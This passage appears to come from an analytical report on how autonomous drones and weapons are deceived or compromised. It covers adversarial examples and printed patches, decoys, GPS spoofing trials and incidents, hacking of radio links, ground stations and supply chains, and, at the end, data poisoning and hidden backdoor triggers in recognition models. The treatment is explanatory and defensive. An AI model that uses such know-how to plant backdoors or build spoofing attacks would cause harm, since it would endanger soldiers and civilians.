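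The deaths and the drone attack are well established, as is the presence of small computers in Russian drones of this type, a cheap model called the Molniya. New York Times reporters photographed Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, which cost a few hundred dollars, inside two unexploded drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that the modules were its own. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article, though Ukrainian investigators say they examined it.

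The claim that the software chose the target is an inference. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that missing antennas would not prove it, since a drone without a radio link could fly a preprogrammed route. Better evidence comes from an unencrypted Nvidia module, on which Ukrainian specialists found terrain images that the drone could use to navigate and code that, in their view, showed which kinds of objects the system had learned to attack. As a party to the war, Ukraine has an interest in how people see the case, so an independent examination of the code would strengthen the evidence considerably.

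According to Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings are confirmed, the attack would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Hindustan Times and The Insider report her statement without that condition.

Three days before the deaths, Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had already written that Russia had begun to use self-guided Molniyas widely in the Zaporizhzhia region, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Nga triển khai UAV nhựa xốp dùng AI*. He had previously described one that carried only a camera and a computer. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units shot down such drones in the area in late June, though the article reads partly as publicity for the interceptors the units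 used.

The first reports of the strike differ from the later account. That day, the regional administration said that a drone had hit the grounds of the petrol station and damaged cars there, killing two people and wounding nine, including an eight-year-old boy, according to RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026). Death tolls often rise as injured people die in hospital. The difference over where the drone landed matters more, because it affects whether the drone missed and by how far. The early reports may also combine several attacks. УНН's *россияне с утра атакуют АЗС в Запорожье, есть пострадавшие* (2026) quotes the head of the region as saying that Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in the city since the morning.

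If the later account is right, the three people died because the drone could not steer round a building, which would be a malfunction in the strike itself. The software may have recognised the propane tanks correctly. It may also have mistaken something near the apartment block for a propane tank, but no published evidence shows this. The case therefore does not prove that a recognition model mistook civilians or their home for a target.

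Better recognition might not have saved anyone either. People chose the petrol station as the target, and a direct hit on its propane tanks could have killed the customers and staff. Once a commander picks a place full of civilians, the accuracy of a recognition model makes little difference to their safety.

Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said the system had been trained "in virtual reality" to follow particular objects, according to Rzeczpospolita. A developer can easily simulate any number of propane tanks from any angle, but a model trained on such images is first exposed to real dust, glare and clutter when the drone flies over a city.

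### Images made to mislead

The mistakes described so far happen without an enemy's involvement, but an enemy can also look for inputs that cause them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, by no more than a set amount, so that a trained model gives a different output. If *f* is the model and *x* the original image, the attacker looks for a change *δ*, no larger than a limit *ε*, that makes *f*(*x* + *δ*) differ from *f*(*x*). The definition needs the limit because without it, replacing a picture of a tank with an entirely different picture would also count.

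The limit on the size of the change may apply to how much each pixel can vary, in which case the altered image can look identical to the original. For a patch, the limit applies to the area, so the attacker can make any change inside a small region but none outside it.

A simplified model shows why tiny changes can be enough. The explanation comes from an early paper on the subject by Goodfellow and colleagues. Suppose that a class score is a weighted sum of the one million numbers in an image, which run from 0 to 1, and that the average weight is 0.001 in size. The attacker changes every number by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. No human would notice, but every change raises the score, and together they raise it by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10. In the earlier example, a lead of 2 over "lorry" was enough to give "tank" 87 per cent. Random noise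 of the same strength would shift the score by only about 0.01, because most of its effects cancel out.

Real models are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they behave enough like one under small changes to the image for the method to work. The attacker finds which changes to make with the same calculation that developers use for training, except that he keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

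An attacker needs a copy of the model to make this calculation, which researchers call having white-box access. Without a copy, he can design the change on a different model, but it often doesn't work on the real one.

How an altered input reaches the weapon matters as much as how well it fools the model. In a digital attack, the attacker changes the pixel values after the camera has recorded them. These attacks produce the most impressive laboratory results, but using one against a drone in flight would require access to the image data after it leaves the sensor, which is hacking. Tampering with the training images is also hacking. A printed patch stuck on a vehicle reaches the model through the lens, so it is a form of spoofing.

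Printed attacks go back about a decade. In 2017 Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch and showed that a small region of an image can dominate a model's output whatever else is in the picture. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues put printed patterns on road signs and tested them from different distances and angles. The same year, Athalye and colleagues described a way to make such patterns work more reliably under varied viewing conditions. At each design step, a program randomly varies the pattern's angle, size and lighting, and keeps the adjustments that work on average. In their review of this work, Shrestha and colleagues mention that Thys and colleagues later used a printed patch to hide a person from a detector at ground level.

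### Printed patches seen from the air

Fooling image recognition is much easier with a road sign a few metres from a car than with a vehicle seen from a drone. Two experiments from 2026 tested printed patches viewed from above, with different results.

Woo and Lee attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector that they had adapted to overhead images of cars. Their program designed patterns that lowered the highest objectness score in each image. It also penalised colours that printers cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They tested three arrangements: a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof; three strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around the car; and two strips beside it.

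In digital images, the three strips worked best, reducing the objectness score by 85.5 per cent on average. When Woo and Lee printed the patterns and tested them outdoors, the roof patch did better because it stayed visible. It cut the score to roughly 20 to 34 per cent of its normal level. Whether that hides the car depends on the system's detection threshold. A car that normally scores 0.9 would drop to between 0.18 and 0.31, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it, but one with a threshold of 0.15 would still detect it.

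Woo and Lee gave their attacker full knowledge of the detector, so the results show what is possible in conditions that favour the attacker. Adding simulated weather while designing the patterns didn't necessarily make them more robust, though Woo and Lee had expected it to.

Shrestha and colleagues allowed more carefully for the limits of printers and cameras. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out which ones their printer could reproduce, and restricted the design to those. They also accounted for the detail lost at altitude. Their decal was 2 metres wide, or about 36 pixels at 5.6 centimetres per pixel. The design was 256 points wide, so about seven points across its width blended into each pixel, and texture finer than a pixel disappeared.

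The team tested its patterns on 13 combinations of models and conditions, mostly in simulation. Against detectors, the patterns worked little better than a control patch of the same size, and none raised the success rate by more than 2.6 percentage points over it. They did somewhat better against segmentation models, which label every pixel in an image instead of drawing boxes around objects.

The team detected no effect when it put printed decals in front of a real camera. But the test was small, so its result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 13.3 per cent, and the simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent. The test therefore shows that the attack does not succeed often outdoors, but cannot show that it fails there.

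Results from other physical tests are also mixed. Shrestha and colleagues cite two studies that reached different conclusions. Du and colleagues put patches on and near cars and found that the attack carried over to the real world. Hartnett and colleagues found real-world attacks much harder than earlier work had suggested and thought the real threat might be smaller. Den Hollander and colleagues found that patches lose their effect as the camera moves away. Lian and colleagues doubt that anyone can compare such results properly, because no two outdoor tests have the same light, weather and viewing angle.

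In combat, the patch also has to hide the vehicle in most of the many images a drone takes during its approach. If it worked in 80 per cent of images, and each image were an independent trial, the vehicle would stay hidden through ten images in a row only 11 per cent of the time. The true figure would be higher because successive images look alike, but the patch still has to work from several distances and angles, and with mud on it.

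Defenders may be able to get the copy of the model they need from drones that fail to explode. Ukrainian specialists could read the contents of the Nvidia module because nobody had encrypted it. If defenders can also recover a usable recognition model from a captured computer, they can design a patch against the exact software the next drones will carry. Encryption and frequent changes to the model would make this harder.

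### Decoys, covers and the case for crude methods

A decoy is a false object, such as an inflatable tank, that resembles a real target. Camouflage makes a real target harder to see or recognise. Armies used both long before recognition models existed, and neither requires knowing how the enemy's software works. If an inflatable tank produces nearly the same pixels as a real one, any model that recognises the real one will probably classify the copy as a tank too.

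A precisely calculated pattern that fools target recognition in the laboratory may fail when a change in angle, range or weather blurs a few details. A decoy relies on its overall shape, which remains visible from far away, and a poor camera or a hazy day makes it more convincing. Decoys are therefore the main reason not to play down the threat of deception just because laboratory attacks fail when conditions change.

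A comparison by Shrestha and colleagues supports part of this reply. They tested their optimised patches against control patches of the same size and found that most of the apparent success against detectors came from having an object on the vehicle, with little contribution from the optimised pattern. A tarpaulin may therefore hide a lorry from this kind of software nearly as well as a pattern that took months to compute. The finding comes mainly from simulation, and it concerns hiding real vehicles, so it does not show how often a fake one would attract an attack.

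The CSIS report, by contrast, says that AI-powered software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. This is plausible in some cases. A heat camera can reveal that a decoy tank has no warm engine, and a model trained on many images of decoys may detect seams and proportions that a tired pilot overlooks. But the advantage lasts only until the enemy puts a heater in the decoy or changes its shape, which fits CSIS's remark that the models need constant updates. Armies have little reason to publish how often their weapons attack decoys, so outsiders cannot tell how well the software counters them.

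On balance, the objection is convincing against printed patterns, because the outdoor results are too weak and inconsistent for an army to rely on such patterns to protect its vehicles. But it doesn't show that recognition software is hard to deceive, because the cheaper methods don't depend on the fine detail that distance and weather destroy.

Deception also makes the base-rate problem worse. In the example with 20 targets among 10,000 objects, 84 per cent of the alarms were wrong. If the enemy completely hides ten targets under covers, the model raises 9 or 10 correct alarms and still about 100 false ones, so the share of wrong alarms rises to 91 per cent. If the enemy instead leaves all the targets in the open and adds 100 decoys that the model accepts as often as real targets, the share is also 91 per cent.

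Decoys and hidden targets can endanger civilians in different ways. A weapon that hits an inflatable tank in an empty field wastes its warhead, as the enemy wanted, but hurts nobody. If the enemy has put the decoy next to a farmhouse, the explosion may kill the people inside. Whether it is lawful to place a decoy there is a separate question from whether it fools the weapon. A drone that fails to find the covered lorries keeps searching, and the longer it searches, the more tractors and delivery vans it passes that might score above the threshold.

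## False satellite navigation signals

A drone can recognise its targets correctly and still attack the wrong place if it has miscalculated its own position. Many weapons determine their position using the United States' Global Positioning System (GPS) or a similar system such as Europe's Galileo. A receiver for these systems sends nothing to the satellites, so it cannot check with them that a signal is genuine.

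### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite broadcasts a signal that gives the satellite's position and the time of sending. The receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. GPS satellites orbit at about 20,000 kilometres, so a signal from directly overhead takes about 0.07 seconds to arrive.

One distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around that satellite. Three spheres meet in at most two points, one of which is usually far out in space, so three satellites would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock. But it has a cheap one, and a clock error of a thousandth of a second distorts every distance by 300 kilometres. Because the error is the same for all satellites, the receiver can treat it as a fourth unknown and use a fourth satellite to calculate it. For each satellite *i*,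 it sets up this equation:

ρᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c·b

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance to the satellite, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. Four satellites give four equations, which the receiver solves for x, y, z and b. If it picks up more than four, it can detect a single faulty satellite by checking whether the distances agree.

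### Why the receiver reports nothing wrong

The format of civil GPS signals is public. Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that these signals are also unencrypted, carry no proof of their origin, and contain mostly predictable data. Military GPS signals are hard to imitate because they are designed to be unpredictable. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) notes that authenticated signals remain largely unavailable to civilian users.

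Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a transmitter much closer to the receiver can easily overpower them. A spoofer imitates several satellites at once and makes all the false distances fit the same false location. The receiver then calculates that location as its position, and its check for faulty satellites detects no problem because the distances agree with one another.

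An autopilot that receives a false position can steer a drone off course. For example, if false signals make a drone that is on course appear to be 5 kilometres east of its planned route, the autopilot steers it 5 kilometres west to compensate. The instruments then show the drone on course when it is really 5 kilometres west of its route.

When jamming leaves a receiver without a usable signal, the receiver can report the loss, and the weapon can switch to its motion sensors or break off the attack. A spoofed receiver reports no loss, so it doesn't trigger either response.

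In 1995, the cable to the GPS antenna of the cruise ship Royal Majesty came loose after the ship left Bermuda, and the navigation system began to estimate its position from compass and speed alone. The crew did not notice, and the ship drifted 31 kilometres off course and ran aground near Nantucket. Afterwards, according to Bhatti and Humphreys, manufacturers made the loss of satellite signals more obvious on the bridge, and a second receiver became standard. The clearer warning would also help against jamming, but neither change protects a ship from spoofing, because the receivers never lose a signal and both pick up the same false ones.

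### The Texas trials

On 19 June 2012, a University of Texas team tried to take over a helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The university owned the drone, which was about 1.5 metres long and a type that police forces used. The team had not modified it. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the test.

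The drone was hovering about 18 metres above the ground when the team began transmitting false GPS signals from a hilltop 620 metres away. The signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot made it descend. The drone measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height from GPS, but its software still used the vertical speed from GPS, which was enough to cause the descent. A second sensor is therefore only a partial safeguard if the software combines its readings with false ones.

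A safety pilot had to stand by to keep the drone from drifting out of control. The team achieved short-term control in three dimensions and concluded that it is difficult to steer a drone precisely but not to make it crash. To steer it, an attacker must track the drone's true position continuously and predict how its autopilot will react.

A year later, members of the team spoofed a 65-metre yacht, the White Rose of Drachs, in the Mediterranean with its captain's consent. Their transmitter was aboard, in a box that UT Austin compares to a briefcase. Without setting off any alarm, they made the yacht appear to drift sideways, as if pushed by an ocean current. The captain corrected the apparent drift, which kept the displayed position within 200 metres of the planned line but moved the yacht itself about 700 metres off that line.

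Bhatti and Humphreys designed software to detect such attacks by comparing the GPS position with the one expected from the ship's compass and speed. They ran it on the recorded data with five different timings. It never raised the alarm before the yacht was 200 metres off course in the slow first stage of the attack, but it did in four of the five runs in the faster second stage. They doubt that the instruments commonly found on ships can reveal a slow attack before the ship is in danger.

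The conditions favoured the attackers, since the transmitter was close to the ship's antennas and the yacht's speed log was out of order. The trial shows that spoofing works once false signals reach the receiver, but not that somebody on shore could have done the same. The finding about slow attacks probably applies to drones too. Wind moves a drone much as a current moves a ship, and cheap motion sensors drift, so software that treats every small discrepancy with GPS as an attack would constantly raise false alarms.

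### Weapons that miss

The simplest result of interference with navigation is that the weapon misses. Russia has heavily jammed GPS throughout the war in Ukraine and significantly reduced the accuracy of American-made guided munitions, according to Small Wars Journal. The size of the effect is hard to judge without hit rates from before and after the jamming, and the evidence concerns jamming more than spoofing.

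A munition that loses GPS can keep navigating with its motion sensors, but its position error grows quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor misreads acceleration by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared. The position error is half that figure multiplied by the square of the time in seconds. After one minute it is 18 metres, which is enough to miss a vehicle, and after ten minutes it is 1.8 kilometres. Long-range drones fly for hours, so they need some way to correct their position en route.

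False signals can also disable a drone without misdirecting it. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, told The Telegraph that Russian transmitters sometimes send dates that are wrong by years or decades, which can make a drone's software freeze or restart. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN relayed his account in May 2026.

Israel, like Russia, has defended itself in this way. Small Wars Journal reports that Israel began to spoof GPS over its own territory in 2024 to defeat incoming drones. The false signals also reach the defender's own population, and the journal reports that receivers in Tel Aviv gave wrong readings as a result.

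Interference doesn't stop every drone. When Ukrainian drones attacked Russia's Baltic oil ports in March 2026, several strayed into neighbouring countries, but others evidently got through, because the port of Primorsk burned for more than two days. UNIDIR's *Electronic warfare and its implications for uncrewed systems* describes autonomous weapons as partly a response to interference, since a drone that finds its own target needs no radio link. Navigating by camera and stored map protects a drone from false satellite signals, but not from errors in the map or the image.

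### Weapons that hit something else

The clearest examples of stray weapons come from the Baltic states. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) describes three incidents within about 48 hours. One drone came down in Lithuania after flying over Belarus. Another entered Latvia from Russia and exploded at around 2:30 a.m. on 25 March. A third hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia at 3:43 a.m. the same night. The station is less than 50 kilometres from Ust-Luga, a Russian port that Ukraine was attacking. Nobody was injured, and the power station kept running.

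By early December, Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days, and six had fallen on Estonian territory, according to figures from Defence Minister Martin Herem reported in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). The six include one that a Romanian fighter shot down in May. UNIAN's summary of a Times report also mentions minor damage to an oil depot in Latvia and says that none of the incidents up to then had caused casualties.

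If Ukraine was aiming at the port, the strike on Auvere was an unintended engagement under the US directive's definition. Herem's possible explanations for the strike include Russian interference and human or technical errors in setting the route. Such errors would make it a malfunction. Officials and analysts quoted by Military Times consider jamming and spoofing a likely cause.

Jamming alone could have sent the drones off course. Some of the targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory. Over that distance, a heading error of 3 degrees puts a drone 52 kilometres off course, more than the distance between Auvere and Ust-Luga. A drone with a working receiver would correct such an error on the way, but the error could go undetected if the receiver were jammed. Where a drone lands therefore does not show whether its receiver picked up false signals or none at all.

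Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, and a former Latvian defence official, Mārtiņš Vargulis, suspect that Russia diverts drones into NATO countries on purpose. Vargulis told The Times that this would let Moscow test NATO's air defences and cause political trouble cheaply. One incident did contribute to the collapse of Latvia's governing coalition. But when Military Times reported on the first incidents in March, Western officials were calling them accidents, and it was unclear whether Russia had diverted the drones deliberately or only as a side effect of defending its ports.

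Faragher said that the false signals make drones register a position deeper inside Russia than their true one, so they correct their course to the west, towards NATO territory. This would happen whether Russia wanted to protect a port or to embarrass Estonia. The Texas trials count against the idea that Russia steered a drone to one particular chimney, because that would have required continuous knowledge of the drone's true position and close control over its autopilot. Pushing drones roughly westwards is far easier, and the border is so close that some would enter Estonia even without precise steering.

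A weapon that chooses its own targets could do more harm after such a diversion than one flying to fixed coordinates. It may be programmed to attack only inside a permitted area, but the software checks this using the position from the receiver. If that position is wrong by 20 kilometres, the drone will search an area 20 kilometres from the intended one. If there are no military vehicles there, anything it identifies as one will be a false alarm. The operator's map would show the same false position, inside the permitted area.

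### Weapons that the enemy captures

In December 2011 Iran captured a CIA RQ-170 surveillance drone almost undamaged. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it fly home automatically by GPS, and had then sent it false coordinates so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan.

Shepard and colleagues call this claim "highly questionable". The drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. Some experts suggested that Iran could have jammed the military signals, causing the drone to fall back on civil ones. That would work only if its designers had programmed it to switch, and outsiders do not know whether they had.

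The trial at White Sands gives a second reason to doubt Iran's account. The Texas team owned its target, could watch it from a nearby hill and still needed a safety pilot. Iran would have had to guide a secret stealth aircraft to a fairly gentle landing. The drone's good condition shows that it did not crash hard, but a malfunction could also have brought it down gently. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*, a University of Texas account from 2012, notes that neither the CIA nor the Department of Defense had explained the loss. Iran did have the drone, but its account of how it got it remains unproven.

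According to The Times, Poland and Lithuania have warned that Russia may be collecting Ukrainian drones to stage an attack on a NATO country and blame Ukraine. Russia would not need spoofing to collect them, since some drones crash without exploding. There is good evidence that interference makes weapons miss, fairly good evidence that it has sent some into the wrong country, and much less evidence that anyone has used false signals to capture a weapon intact.

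### Civil aircraft and ships

Airliners and merchant ships use the same open signals, so interference meant for drones affects them too. Six European states told the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, that interference had affected almost 123,000 flights, according to Radionavigation Lab's *Interference in European Skies* (2025). Lemos's *Electronic warfare puts commercial GPS users on notice* gives the period as the first four months of 2025, so the average was about 1,000 flights a day. The figure includes any kind of interference, and most of the flights presumably landed without trouble. Airliners also carry motion sensors that can track their position without satellites.

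Todd Humphreys, who led the Texas trials, attributes much of the Russian interference to the war. But he thinks signals from places far from the front, such as Kaliningrad, are more likely to be offensive than defensive. Ivo Müürsepp of Tallinn University of Technology thinks the transmitters along Russia's border are mainly there to protect important sites from drones, according to ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*. Both explanations may be right for different transmitters, and a pilot who loses GPS cannot tell which applies.

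Inside GNSS cites an estimate by the Maritime Information Cooperation and Awareness Center that jamming affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz during the 12-day war between Iran and Israel in June 2025. Traffic through the strait fell by 20 per cent because ships limited their passages to daylight, when crews can see the coast and other ships. An Iranian deputy minister acknowledged that the country was disrupting GPS "for military and security purposes". The heads of three UN agencies, including the IMO, which regulates shipping, have expressed "grave concern" about such interference with ships and aircraft.

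### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243

On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. JAMnews' *Crashed AZAL plane was fully operational prior to Grozny* cites media reports that Russian air defences near Grozny hit the aircraft while responding to a Ukrainian drone attack.

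Kazakhstan, which is leading the investigation, found in a preliminary report in February 2025 that something had struck the aircraft twice in quick succession as it was about to land at Grozny. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakh investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025), the damage was consistent with a missile strike, but the report did not directly blame Russia. The investigators also advised airlines to assess the risks of flying in regions with GPS signal loss, according to Meduza's *Kazakhstan releases preliminary report on Azerbaijan Airlines plane crash* (2025). Russia's aviation agency replied that the report drew no conclusions about the cause.

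The interim report of 29 December 2025 went further, attributing the damage "presumably" to parts of a warhead, but said that the warhead's origin could not be established, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings*, from the Azerbaijani outlet Report, is more definite. It names a Russian Pantsir-S air-defence system and says that electronic warfare had completely disrupted the aircraft's communications. A brief automated summary by Daryo, a Central Asian news site, mentions a 2026 statement that blamed an unintentional act of Russian air defence, but does not say who issued the statement.

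Specialists have analysed the aircraft's GPS units, and by 20 March 2026 Kazakhstan had received all the expert findings it had requested, according to The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* (2026). In April, Russia and Azerbaijan reached a settlement that included compensation for the victims' families. Report's *Kazakhstan continues probe into AZAL crash near Aktau* (2026) confirms that the investigation was still open on 1 May.

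The evidence for a warhead is much stronger than the evidence that interference contributed to the crash. The signal loss also points to jamming rather than spoofing. Jamming could have contributed if it took the aircraft off its expected path or made the aircraft harder for controllers to track, but the interim findings do not establish this. Armies use jammers and missile batteries to protect the same places from drones, so an airliner approaching Grozny that morning could have encountered both without either making the other more dangerous.

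## Hacking of weapons, their links and their suppliers

False satellite signals can send a drone to the wrong place, but a hacker with access to its software, data or commands can do more. The hacker can spy on the drone, for instance by copying its video or planned route, or disable it so that it fails when its owner needs it. The hacker can also alter the drone's behaviour by changing a setting that it will later apply on its own, or take control of it while it is in use.

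Much of the public evidence comes from the United States, where the Department of Defense has testers attack its own systems. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed reports of such tests from 2012 to 2017, mostly on weapons still under development. GAO named no weapons, for secrecy. It also warned that each example applied to a single system and that developers might have fixed the flaw before the weapon entered service.

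### The radio link

A remotely piloted drone receives its orders and sends back its video by radio. If the link is unencrypted, anyone in range with a suitable receiver may be able to watch the video. To disable or steer the drone, an intruder has to send messages that it accepts as genuine. Authentication can make this very hard. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each message and attaches the code. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores any message whose code does not match.

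Military systems do not always have this protection. GAO listed unencrypted communications among the basic failings that let testers take control of weapons. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, later reported that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio had caused "critical mission disruptions" in fiscal year 2023. Disrupting a mission is much easier than taking over a weapon, so this is evidence that such attacks can disable systems but not that they can take control of them.

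A drone that flies without a link closes this route to intruders, but its operator cannot recall it.

### The ground station and the command network

An intruder who gets into the ground station can command the drone without forging messages, because the station attaches valid codes to his orders just as it does to the operator's. In tests GAO reviewed, one team displayed a message on users' screens with instructions to insert two quarters to continue. Another team took over the operators' terminals, watched in real time what the operators were seeing and could manipulate the system.

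Access to one account can lead to others. One system limited each user's permissions by role but did not encrypt its internal communications, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in with them. Another system kept out remote attackers but not insiders or "near-siders", people who can physically reach a system without having permission to use it, such as a visitor touring a warship.

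An intruder who breaks into a command network may be able to see many units at once. The US Army is building such a network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. In September 2025, Army technology official Gabriele Chiulli signed a memo describing "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" in an early version, as Pomerleau reported in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Reuters' *Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army* quotes another passage: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". With these gaps, an army cannot tell an intruder using a stolen account from the soldier who owns it.

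Stone (2025) reports in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* that Anduril, one of the companies building the network, said the memo described an outdated state of the programme. The Army said it had mitigated several of the risks. Both replies are plausible, because the memo dealt with a prototype, and armies review prototypes to find such flaws before soldiers depend on them. The flaws are also not evidence that an enemy broke into the network.

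By August 2026 the network combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, for tasks from radio communications to drone operations, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army leaders said that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with a memo's finding that fundamental controls were deficient. They also said that they had excluded vendors who could not meet the requirements. That should help, but the Army still has to secure each of the more than 40 applications.

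### The weapon's own software

Software in modern weapons can switch a system on and off, aim a missile, fly an aircraft and maintain the pilot's oxygen supply. An intruder who gains access to this software can potentially observe, disable, alter or control all of these functions. In one test, two people took an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it.

Scanning, a basic technique that most attackers would use, was enough to shut down parts of some systems. One team had to stop its test after a scan because of safety concerns.

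Developers already knew about some of the flaws. In one case they had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and testers used the same flaws to take control. The officials in charge said they had identified a solution but for some reason had not put it in place. They blamed the contractor.

Operators often failed to notice the test teams. One team worked undetected for several weeks. Nobody discovered another team, even though it deliberately made no effort to hide. One system's intrusion alarm responded to the testers, but the operators ignored it because it was always red. When a team rebooted a system to put it briefly out of action, the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Hacking is therefore harder to notice in a weapon that often malfunctions, because its crew is used to the symptoms.

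Some officials who manage weapon programmes considered the tests unrealistic because the testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. The test organisations and the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, disagreed, saying that the extra information makes up for the testers' lack of time. Testers usually have days or weeks (one team had only 41 hours), while an enemy can spend months or years on a system.

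The reply is convincing about the flaws, which exist no matter who finds them. But the tests cannot show how often an enemy would succeed in war. An enemy would first have to reach the system, and GAO's examples do not show how hard that would have been for each weapon.

### Software updates

Armies have to update the software in their weapons. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day too late, and recognition models for drones need new battlefield images to stay accurate. But an attacker who tampers with an update can change how a weapon behaves without going near it.

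A weapon can check an update much as it checks an order. The developer attaches a digital signature made with a secret key, and the weapon rejects any update whose signature is invalid. A valid signature shows who released the software and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the software was harmless when the developer signed it. If an intruder inserted code before the signing, every weapon that receives the update will accept it.

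Few public tests cover attacks through suppliers. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) recommends cyber assessments of supply chains and of "software factories", where developers assemble and test new versions, to make testing more adequate. That suggests existing tests do not cover them well. In 2018, GAO found that testers could not fully assess one system because it used the contractor's corporate networks, which they had no permission to attack.

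The Department of Defense has since tightened its rules for writing software. Under an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers must treat code written by AI as unverified, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. They must review it as rigorously as code written by people, and a human must approve any change that AI makes to functions critical for security or safety. Developers must also record which AI models and significant datasets they used, so that others can trace a faulty component. Under these rules, reviewers could catch an intruder's code as well as honest mistakes, but they may take a few lines that lower a detection threshold for a routine adjustment.

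### Parts and commercial software

A supplier can give an intruder access to a weapon years before anybody launches it. A chip or program with a hidden function could send out data, stop working at a chosen moment or let the intruder in later. The weapon's owner may be unable to inspect the chip or program, particularly if the supplier keeps the design secret. The problem affects Russia as well as the United States. The Russian drones found near Zaporizhzhia contained Nvidia computers, which the drones' makers had not designed.

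An intruder can exploit a weakness already in a product without corrupting its supplier. GAO found that several weapon systems used commercial or open-source software whose default password nobody had changed. Testers looked up the password on the internet and gained administrator rights over that software. One team guessed another administrator password in nine seconds, though a test official told GAO that such times mean little when an enemy can keep trying for months.

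The danger from deliberately corrupted hardware is less certain. GAO considered counterfeit parts a cybersecurity risk, but the tests it reviewed did not cover them, so the results don't show whether any weapon contained a dangerous part.

Governments have some power over suppliers through their contracts. In a later audit, GAO found that some weapons contracts had no cybersecurity requirements or only unclear ones, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress*. A contractor who delivers an insecure weapon under such a contract may still have met its terms.

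### Training data and hidden triggers

A recognition model learns from labelled images, so anyone who can change the images or labels can change what it learns. This is called data poisoning. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, warned armed forces about it in a 2018 paper. In the simplest form, the attacker supplies examples that make the trained model less accurate overall. The owner will probably discover this, because the model will do badly on test images.

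A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to discover. The attacker wants the model to label ordinary images correctly, but to give a label the attacker has chosen when a particular mark appears in the image.

Suppose that developers train a model on 100,000 images, and an intruder adds 200 pictures of tanks with a certain mark on the roof, all labelled "lorry". These pictures make up only about 0.2 per cent of the training set, but every tank with the mark in that set is labelled "lorry". Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce errors, and it can reduce errors on these pictures by treating the mark as strong evidence for "lorry". Whether 200 pictures are enough depends on the model, the mark and the method of training.

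In the earlier example of a model with three classes, an image of a tank produced the numbers 5, 3 and 1. If the mark adds 4 to the number for "lorry" and changes nothing else, the confidence scores change as follows:

| Class | Number without mark | Confidence | Number with mark | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 5 | 86.7% | 5 | 11.9% |
| Lorry | 3 | 11.7% | 7 | 87.9% |
| Car | 1 | 1.6% | 1 | 0.2% |

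A weapon that attacks anything it rates as more than 50 per cent likely to be a tank would attack the first vehicle and ignore the second. The intruder could also train the model to label marked lorries as tanks. If he chose a mark that the weapon's owner already paints on its own lorries, the weapon would attack those lorries.

Testing the model on 10,000 clean images would not reveal the tampering, because none of them contains the mark. Testers also can't try every possible mark, since even a grid of 10 by 10 black and white squares has about 10³⁰ variants. They have a better chance if they inspect the training images, where 200 mislabelled tanks may stand out. But a developer who bought a finished model from a supplier may never have seen those images.

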